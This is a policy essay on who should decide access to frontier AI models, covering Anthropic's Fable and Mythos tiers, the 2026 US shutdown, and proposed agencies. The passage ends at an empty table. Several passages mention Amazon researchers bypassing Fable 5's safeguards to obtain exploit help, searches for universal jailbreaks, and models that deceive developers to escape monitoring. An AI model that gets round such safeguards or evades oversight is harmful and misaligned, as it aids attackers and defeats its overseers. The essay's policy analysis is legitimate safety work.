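# Does AI governance need a specialised government body, or are standards and certification enough?

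## How access to frontier AI is decided

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. For most of the field's history, their developers alone decided who could use them. Governments, especially the US government, now intervene on national security grounds, because a model that can find and fix software flaws can also help attackers exploit them. An *access decision* determines who may use a model, in what form, when and on what conditions. Some people want a permanent public authority with its own experts to make these decisions, while others would rely on published technical standards and qualified testers who certify that developers have met them.

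### One model, several configurations

On 9 November 2026, the American developer Anthropic released a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version describes the pair as "two configurations" with identical weights. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model responds.

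Two names understate the variety. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides vetted security users into three tiers, and according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), business customers outside the programme can still reach Mythos through a separate product, Claude Security. Someone who works on software security therefore has five routes to the same model:

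| Route | Who may use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Any paying customer | General work; an older model answers many cybersecurity and biology requests |
| Claude Security | Any Claude Enterprise customer | Scanning code for flaws and tracking repairs |
| Mythos 5.2, Defense Access | Verified organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws |
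| Mythos 5.2, Red Team Access | Verified organisations, by default up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to test them; writing exploits |
| Mythos 5.2, Specialized Access | Verified organisations, by default up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

The model is the same throughout the table, but everything else varies. This includes the *safeguards*, the measures that limit harmful use, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and checks on users. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for risky requests, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and pass them to a less capable model. The vetted tiers progressively relax these filters.

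The *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts (also called scaffolding), varies too. Anthropic offers Claude Security, a narrow harness, without the vetting it requires for direct use of Mythos, presumably because customers who can only have code scanned have little opportunity for misuse. The company applies similar reasoning to firms that want to build defensive products on its models. So far, it accepts applications only for products whose customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output.

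Access also depends on the *deployment context*, meaning who uses the model, for what, with which permissions and under what supervision. The same commands run against a bank's network can be a security test or a crime, depending on whether the bank has agreed to the attack. A company or government body that wants Red Team Access for its own testing team must therefore confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Every organisation that applies for this tier, including specialist testing firms, must also attest to background checks, controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

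A *configuration* is a particular combination of model, harness, safeguards and deployment context. Access decisions are always about one or more configurations, although people debating access tend to name only the model ("should Mythos be public?").

### From general release to withdrawal

A decision-maker can release a model to everyone, release it with conditions, limit it to vetted users, delay it, or withdraw it after release. Anthropic used several of these options for its strongest models in the spring and summer of 2026. In April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of security teams and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing. Less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it launched a public version, Fable 5. As conditions of that release, Anthropic diverted flagged requests to a weaker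 model and kept all traffic for 30 days to look for misuse.

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to the models. Anthropic suspended them for all customers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The company restored them within weeks.

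Delaying a release is an older practice, but it gets less attention. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to give people time to study each version before the next. An executive order of June 2026 provides for another kind of delay, in which developers may voluntarily let the US government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release.

A developer can withdraw access to a model only while it keeps the weights to itself. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) pointed out in *Position Paper* that once anyone can download a model, copies spread worldwide and nobody can recall them. Hurel adds that these open-weight models have come much closer to the best closed ones on cybersecurity tests, and that skilled users with good supporting software can close part of the remaining gap. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and its own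 supporting software to do most of the work of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. Controlling access to the newest closed models does not fully prevent people from using open-weight models or from getting more out of weaker models with supporting software.

### Whose access?

RUSI distinguishes three kinds of access that public debate tends to conflate. Governments want to see and assess a model, sometimes before anyone else. *Independent evaluators*, organisations outside the developer that test its models or audit its safety practices, want access so they can provide assurance. Security defenders want to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them.

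Defenders and evaluators need different kinds of access. A defender needs a working tool with some safeguards relaxed. An evaluator may need a version with hardly any safeguards, to learn what the model could do for someone who got round them. Anthropic gives outside testers versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. A developer may welcome a government as a tester but be wary of it as a regulator. Hurel reports such wariness towards the EU AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models.

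Nobody has settled how much access is enough. The EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define the word. The American executive order uses the term "trusted partners", which has no established criteria, according to a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Hurel objects that such labels are political designations used in place of technical ones.

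*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) had raised the same problem about developers two years earlier, calling their access decisions ad hoc and opaque. It proposed that developers test a model under each style of access, assess the risk that each class of user poses, and commit in advance to conditions for granting and revoking access. Anthropic's tiers do some of this. The company publishes what each class of applicant must show and how long most reviews should take, and rejected applicants may reapply after seven days. But it reserves sole discretion to narrow or withdraw access when it sees a breach of its policies, and Hurel's question about recourse for people who are excluded still applies.

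### Certificates and licences

Anthropic's programme also uses standards and certification, but applies them to the users of AI rather than to the AI. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own staff has to prove that it runs a serious security programme, and one acceptable proof is a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

That certificate depends on several organisations. A standards body publishes the *technical standard*, a specification of what an organisation must do, measure or achieve. (Lawyers also use "standard" to mean an open-ended norm, such as reasonable care.) Auditors check the company against the specification; a physical product or an AI model would be tested instead. If the company passes, the certifier issues a *certification*, a formal statement that the company meets the standard. The certifier may also hold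 an *accreditation*, official recognition that it is competent to do this work. A stranger can therefore rely on the certificate without inspecting the company, provided that the standard covers the right things and every check is done honestly.

A certificate is a condition of access only when a law, a customer or a developer requires it. Even then, it may not be enough. Anthropic, for example, warns applicants that having the listed documents does not guarantee approval. A licence is itself permission, granted by an authority with legal power. The authority can attach conditions, revoke the licence, and punish those who act without one. It may require certificates from applicants, but it can also consider matters that no standard anticipated, within the limits set by law.

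A government body can be combined with private certification. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, the Commerce Department would license the private organisations that assess the largest developers. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, those organisations would judge whether a developer's published safety framework is adequate to hold catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The licence would work much like an accreditation, and assessors would have to exercise judgement well beyond checking whether requirements are met. There is no single legal definition of a frontier model. The bill would require assessment only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, while the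 June executive order sets its threshold by a classified measure of a model's ability in cybersecurity.

### Writing, testing, deciding, enforcing

All these arrangements require someone to write the criteria, test against them, decide what follows from the results, and enforce that decision. Anthropic does all four jobs in its verification programme, with help from the US government in reviewing applicants for the top tier. The jobs may be easy to confuse because one organisation does them all.

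Tests can inform the decision to release a model, but when the results are mixed, someone still has to decide how much remaining risk is tolerable. Before Fable 5 went public, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets round a model's safeguards, and found none. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic published both results and released the model. It reasoned that complete prevention was probably impossible, but that it could make any remaining jailbreak slow and costly enough to catch. Another decision-maker could have read the same results and waited.

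Deciding on access and enforcing that decision can also be separate. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, an article for the security magazine War on the Rocks, Rasser (2026) treats creating an evaluator and creating the power to act on its findings as two problems. Rasser argues that if an agency can only test, the government will resort to emergency tools meant for other purposes, and that power without a credible tester leads to restrictions that aren't based on validated findings. The events of June 2026 fit this worry fairly well. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, observed that the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic before the classified testing in the executive order could have started.

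### Who does what now

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the weights and still make most access decisions. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* mapped the main US government offices as of June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for the Commerce Department under voluntary agreements with developers. The executive order gave a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, by having its director determine which models the order covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, administers export controls and had dealt mostly with chips and chipmaking equipment before it turned to Anthropic's models.

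UK AISI is a government body that tests models but has no regulatory powers. Mint's *AI oversight* notes that UK AISI had early access to Mythos. The EU AI Office can require information and access by law. METR, a non-profit, is the best-known private evaluator. Both METR and UK AISI tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

### The question in dispute

When access to a frontier model bears on national security, a *standing authority* could make the decision. This would be a permanent government body with its own expert staff, guaranteed access to models and a legal role in access decisions. Its supporters expect it to judge configurations as they arise and learn from each case. The alternative is to put as much of the judgement as possible into published standards, let qualified testers certify against them, and base access on the certificate. Either system could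 suffer *capture*, in which a regulator or certifier comes to favour the interests of those it oversees.

Few people want only a specialised government body or only standards and certification. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, but somebody would still have to write those rules in a form that testers can apply. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing, and against a regulator under White House control. In Congress, Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review and considers outside audits insufficient on their own.

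Much of the American debate is now about options between a specialised government body and standards and certification alone. RAND, a research institute, outlined four ways to secure compliance with AI security requirements: standards that the government enforces, government authorisation of developers for federal use, an industry consortium that certifies its members, and self-regulation with government help. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raised the possibility that industry and the administration would converge on a *supervised self-regulatory body*, a private, industry-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's oversight. The model is FINRA, which regulates American securities brokers in this way.

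## The American access restrictions of 2026

When the US government restricted access to two developers' models in June 2026, it had no regulator for frontier AI and no technical standard to apply. Officials relied on a ten-day-old executive order, on export-control powers that nobody had used to control access to a model before, and on requests that companies were formally free to refuse.

### The June executive order

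President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two months after the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The framework would include the 30-day government review, let developers ask whether a model in development was a "covered frontier model", and let them help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days for the review, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A White House spokeswoman called the final order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security.

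The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The NSA director uses a classified test to decide which models are covered, and officials share the results with developers "as appropriate". CAISI has no role of its own in the text, and its parent agency is only consulted.

The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, including export control.

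### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which the non-profit filed when it later sued for government records. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) carried. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

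Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a particular exporter that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the department normally keeps such letters secret and uses them for dealings with specific parties, such as those that may be involved in weapons programmes. Lutnick's letter instead applied to all foreigners, anywhere in the world. As the Harvard Law Review noted, it remains unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt from an American server is an export.

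Officials gave two different reasons for the restriction. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Keeping foreigners out makes sense if the worry is foreign spies, but a total shutdown works better if the government needs time to repair its systems, because an attacker's nationality then hardly matters. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials wanted a total shutdown all along and knew their order would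 cause one. That is plausible, but the government hasn't confirmed it.

The order followed a security finding by Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also develops its own. Amazon's researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic disputed the finding's significance. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had received only verbal evidence from the government, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company had tried, including one of its own small, cheap ones, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

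If those results are right, the finding was weak grounds for withdrawing a product. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the finding down, and the government has published no evidence that would let outsiders judge. Officials may also know things about foreign intelligence services that they can't disclose.

Few parts of the government seem to have had a formal say. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Ten days before the letter, the president had assigned the NSA's director to judge which models had dangerous cyber capabilities. On 18 June a bipartisan group of House members asked Lutnick to explain the restrictions and to say whether rival companies should expect the same treatment, according to Duncan (2026) in the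 Washington Post.

### How access came back

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The partners were organisations listed in an annex, and their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in early August.

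Fable 5 stayed restricted when Mythos was allowed a limited return, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos had fewer safeguards, but the government could check a list of its users one by one. Fable 5 was meant for anybody, and its safety depended on the safeguards that Amazon had got past.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that, in the company's own tests, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

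Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June in a letter seen by Reuters. According to DW's summary, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore became available again subject to conditions, much as they would have under a licence.

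Published accounts differ on how long the restrictions lasted. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days, from the order to the letter that ended it. De Mooy counts 19, because Anthropic didn't restore access until 1 July. Neither figure applies to every Mythos 5 user, since some organisations regained access earlier and others were still waiting on 1 July.

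### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it would start, at the government's request, with a small group of trusted partners whose identities it had shared with the government. The group had around 20 members, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* traced the request to two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The administration would approve customers case by case, reasoning that a staggered release would let US intelligence agencies spot threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models. This is a sensible argument for some delay, and it overlapped with OpenAI's own safety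 plan. In the company's tests, the strongest model, Sol, found bugs in web browsers and produced building blocks for an attack, but not a complete working attack. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't capture every way of using a model, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for releasing it in phases.

OpenAI still objected that the government's process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders, and should not become the long-term default. It cooperated because it thought that was the quickest way to a broad release. The administration gave its approval on 8 July, and OpenAI released the models generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

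It is unclear how voluntary this was. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. It infers this from the order of events and doesn't report any explicit threat to OpenAI. Still, OpenAI had watched its main competitor lose its newest products overnight, and it probably considered that the same could happen to it. The article concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

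### The unpublished framework

The framework required by the June order was supposed to turn these improvisations into a repeatable process. A White House official said it was complete by the deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August White House staff went through the final version with a group of invited companies. The White House declined to publish it, and most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people briefed on those meetings.

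According to the accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models and expressly places no restriction on them after release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pointed out that this seems to exempt the Chinese open-weight models that most worry Washington. Some companies that build open models are unhappy to be exempt because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

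The review lasts up to 30 days. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access. That limit could matter a good deal because companies often use their strongest models internally well before release. De Mooy observes that nobody outside knows what starts the review period, what would justify an extension, or what happens if the 30 days pass without a decision.

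Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge. It is unclear how they settle disagreements, who qualifies as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one.

Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records in August under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) examines the index the government had to supply. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a model.

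Those messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already clearing partners about five weeks before the framework was finished. According to the index, the partners were drawn from confidential customer lists that ONCD received, which suggests that developers nominate their own customers and officials then approve them. If so, an organisation that isn't already a customer may have no way to be considered. De Mooy worries that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups could be left out this way.

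The government cites national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of White House deliberations. Some secrecy is reasonable, because customer lists are commercially sensitive and a developer that knew the exact test could tune a model to stay just under the threshold. The case for keeping the whole framework secret seems weaker. The June order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and in August a White House official explained the refusal to publish by saying that unclassified material need not be "broadcast" to everyone. By October, the government was arguing that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security. De Mooy notes that the government has long published thresholds in export-control rules, such as encryption strength, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

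In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, according to Semafor. It was still unpublished in November. The administration has been more open about a separate voluntary accord with six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House announced on 3 December that the companies would hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The announced milestones cover the companies' internal controls, not who may use a model.

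### Tests, reasons and appeals

The table sets out what is publicly known about how officials reached each decision.

| Decision | What was tested, and by whom | Criteria | Written reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Amazon tested Fable 5's safeguards; no government test is public | None published | A letter naming foreign military intelligence as the risk, without technical details | None announced; Anthropic could apply for licences |
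| Mythos 5 for listed organisations, 26 June | Commerce assessed "diversion risks"; its method is unknown | "Appropriate safeguards", undefined | A letter to Anthropic | None announced for organisations left off the list |
| End of the controls, 30 June | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | None published | A letter citing Anthropic's commitments | None announced if Commerce reimposes controls |
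| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July | OpenAI and outside testers; officials saw a preview of its capabilities | None published | None published | None announced; OpenAI could formally refuse |
| Reviews under the August framework | The government, with a classified cyber benchmark | Classified threshold; other terms reportedly undefined | Unknown | Unknown; the June order creates no enforceable rights |

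The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so a lack of testing was not the main problem. But nobody had settled in advance what result would be good enough, or how serious a bypass had to be before the government would step in. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding might have scored low on such a scale, if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale would also have given the two sides something specific to argue about.

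The lack of a process did harm. Businesses lost a tool they depended on with no warning and no date for its return, and security teams lost one they were using to find flaws. OpenAI had to change its launch plans without any published rule to consult. The benefits are much harder to assess. Government agencies may have used those weeks to fix serious weaknesses, but they have published no evidence of it.

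These events also don't show what kind of process would have been better. A permanent authority with its own experts might have tested Amazon's claim within a day and left Fable 5 available, or it might have ordered the same shutdown just as secretly. If Fable 5 had held a certificate instead, Amazon's finding would have cast doubt on the certificate, and somebody would still have had to decide that Friday evening whether to suspend it.

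## The case for a permanent government authority

Supporters of a standing authority want people who already know the model, have dealt with similar claims before and can read the relevant intelligence to make such decisions. No single proposal contains the whole argument, but at its strongest it runs like this:

1. Whether it is safe to give a model to a particular group depends on details that differ from one configuration to the next. (Empirical.)
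2. Judging those details well takes knowledge that people build up over earlier cases. (Empirical.)
3. Some of that knowledge is classified. (Empirical.)
4. Only a permanent public body can hold all of this knowledge, act on it with the force of law and answer to the public for the result. (Partly empirical, partly a judgement about who should have this kind of power.)
5. Congress should therefore create such a body.

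The first step in the argument is the easiest to accept, and the main developers do. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published on 2 June, proposes that CAISI assess a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the risk of the deployed system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), likewise argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on what safeguards its developer has built and how it tests them. Written standards might still cover variation in these factors, but that is a separate dispute.

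The argument depends mostly on the second step, which has less evidence behind it, though the June shutdown provides some. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, reports that the officials who heard about Amazon's finding had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. Other officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but the law didn't require anyone to consult them. Officials' experience seems to be of little use unless they have to be involved in the decision.

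Knowledge about AI also goes out of date quickly. Detailed knowledge of what one model could do in June may be of little use by December. More general knowledge probably lasts longer, such as how people get around safeguards, how long a fix tends to hold, and which test results turned out to be meaningful. An authority would have to focus mostly on learning these general lessons.

The third step is fairly well supported. OpenAI says that private companies cannot replicate certain resources, including classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in weapons of mass destruction. Some tests use data on nuclear weapons design. Outside testers had no way to check Lutnick's warning about foreign military intelligence.

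The need for classified material doesn't mean that only a government body can do the work. Private contractors regularly handle such material for the US government, and Sexton says only that private verifiers would find it more cumbersome to get. Legal power and accountability are better support for the fourth step. A private tester can't order a company to withdraw a product unless a law or contract gives it that power, and voters can't remove its directors. But a public body can also avoid answering for its decisions, as the White House has done with its unpublished framework. Supporters therefore need the law to require written findings and court review as well as a permanent staff.

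### How the knowledge would build up

An authority would start by running baseline tests on each frontier model before release, ideally in several configurations, and keeping the results. If somebody later reported a way round a model's safeguards, staff could check whether the model was doing anything it had not done in the baseline tests, and whether rival models could do the same. The June dispute centred on the second question, and an authority that had tested every developer's models would already have had much of the answer.

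Admittedly, the models Anthropic cited for comparison were public, so any competent tester could have checked them. A government body has a larger advantage with unreleased models, which competitors are unlikely to show one another.

A permanent authority can also keep records of its past decisions and their results. If officials write down what they tested, what conditions they set and why, their successors can compare the predictions with what happened. But the authority sees what happens after it allows a model's release, and rarely learns whether a model it blocked would have been harmless. Its records will therefore show lenient mistakes much more readily than cautious ones, and staff who learn from those records may become more cautious. Evidence from blocked models that are released elsewhere or later would only partly correct this.

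Incident reports would add cases that tests missed. The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a government agency, which would share the report with other agencies and national laboratories. The definition covers theft or malicious modification of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. It doesn't cover a bypass that causes no harm, so Amazon's finding would not have counted, although it led to the most drastic access decision so far. To learn from near misses, an authority would need a broader definition.

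The case for a permanent authority depends on the government keeping a permanent core of experts, and whether the government can do this is unclear. OpenAI proposes temporary tours of duty for experienced researchers, alongside faster hiring and competitive pay. Tours would bring in people who know the latest systems, but those people would take much of what they learn back to industry.

Private evaluators can accumulate knowledge too, though the terms of their access may limit how much. Anthropic's framework would forbid them to copy or keep a developer's confidential information, and it suggests that an agency could assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random. These are sensible protections against leaks and against companies choosing a friendly evaluator, but together they would leave no single evaluator with a complete record of any developer.

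Evaluators who work permanently inside a company would have much less of this problem. Amodei proposed this in September, in the essay that preceded *Part 2*. He said that embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its own stated practices (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to embedding evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the commitment but complained that neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. A statute could give a public authority access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

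### Rasser's agency

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project has proposed one of the more complete designs. It would make CAISI an independent agency with protected funding and fixed terms for its leaders. Congress would also give the agency a narrow emergency power, so that officials no longer had to stretch export controls to cover emergencies.

Ordinarily, the agency would review a model for up to 30 days before release. Third parties would validate the results, and the agency would have to publish unclassified findings. If a credible and acute threat was discovered, the agency could open a 72-hour emergency review, then issue a temporary order, have the finding independently validated, and complete a full written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout. If officials missed a deadline, their order would lapse, and developers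 could challenge the agency in court.

The remedies would rise with the severity of the finding:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who want to misuse the model | Release on conditions, narrower access, more logging |
| A dangerous capability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, mandatory fixes |
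| An acute national security threat | Emergency order, classified review, escalation to other agencies |

Three days is very little time to examine a frontier model, but Rasser argues that the agency would only need to check one specific claim against baselines it already held. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and has pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This gives it something to build on, but doesn't show how fast it can work in an emergency. A baseline also helps less if the claim concerns a harness the agency has never tested, because its staff would first have to reproduce the harness.

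If Rasser's agency had existed on 12 June, it would have tried by Monday 15 June to reproduce Amazon's bypass and compared the results with its earlier tests of Fable 5 and other models. If Anthropic's account is right, the agency might have ordered a patch and left the model available. But Fable 5 also had powerful cyber capabilities behind safeguards that Amazon had partly bypassed, so the case fits the third row of the table as well as the first. The agency would still have had to choose between the two rows, which lead to very different outcomes for customers, but it would have had to explain its choice in writing.

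The emergency process could also have kept restrictions in place longer than the June shutdown, which lasted less than three weeks. A temporary order might last until the full determination, up to 30 days later. But Rasser's order would probably have been narrower, and everyone would have known when it had to end. The lapse rule also creates a risk, because a slow or understaffed agency could let a dangerous model back onto the market just by missing a deadline. Given how little evidence the government published in June, that risk seems reasonable to accept for narrow jailbreaks, but it is harder to accept for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

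### From advice to a veto

Proposals for a stronger public body differ most in what it could do after a bad test result. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* makes the most modest proposal, an enlarged CAISI called CAISI+. Its director would be the principal adviser to the president and the National Security Council on AI risks, and could call emergency meetings and issue threat warnings. CAISI+ would have a small but extremely secure computing cluster, because some tests require the government to host a model's weights and foreign states would try to steal them. The memo leaves subpoenas and compulsory access to models for the White House to study. CAISI+ could therefore learn a good deal, but it would fall short of a standing authority because it would have no legal role in access decisions.

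OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to go through CAISI's evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to disclose the findings and how it had responded. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws that address the same risks.

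Anthropic's framework appeared eight days after OpenAI's, and two days before the government shut down Anthropic's models. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a measure of computation) and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to begin regularly engaging an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of their risk reports.

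In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the framework, Amodei compared this system to aircraft regulation and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail. The framework is more tentative. It lists a government power to block releases as one of several "possible approaches" and lets policymakers begin with something lighter. An agency could step in if a developer skipped the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if either the developer's or the outside evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

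Under an optional limit that Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It could act only if the developer or the evaluator found the danger, or if it showed that they had not done their jobs properly. This would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but it would also stop the agency from acting directly on most of its accumulated expertise. A legislature that wants a permanent agency because it would accumulate expertise should reject this limit and rely on court review to prevent abuse. Anthropic seems to recognise the attraction of public expertise, since it says that a government agency would ideally carry out the evaluations too, and might eventually replace private evaluators.

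The framework also has a gap for limited releases. Developers would have to publish a new system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, when they release a model for general access that is more capable or has materially weaker safeguards. A release only to vetted customers would not require a new card, even if the developer had relaxed many of the safeguards for them. The six-monthly risk reports would cover such releases, but possibly months later.

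Sexton goes further than either company, proposing that every frontier model be assessed for safety before release and that models that fail be withheld from the public. Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could make the decision. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and any decision to block a release would have a time limit. Sexton says the aim is not to give the government a standing veto, but the government would have something very close to one if CAISI ran the process. The memo warns more frankly that a future administration could use control over releases for purposes other than safety.

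| Proposal | Who tests | What the government could do after a bad result | If the government is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
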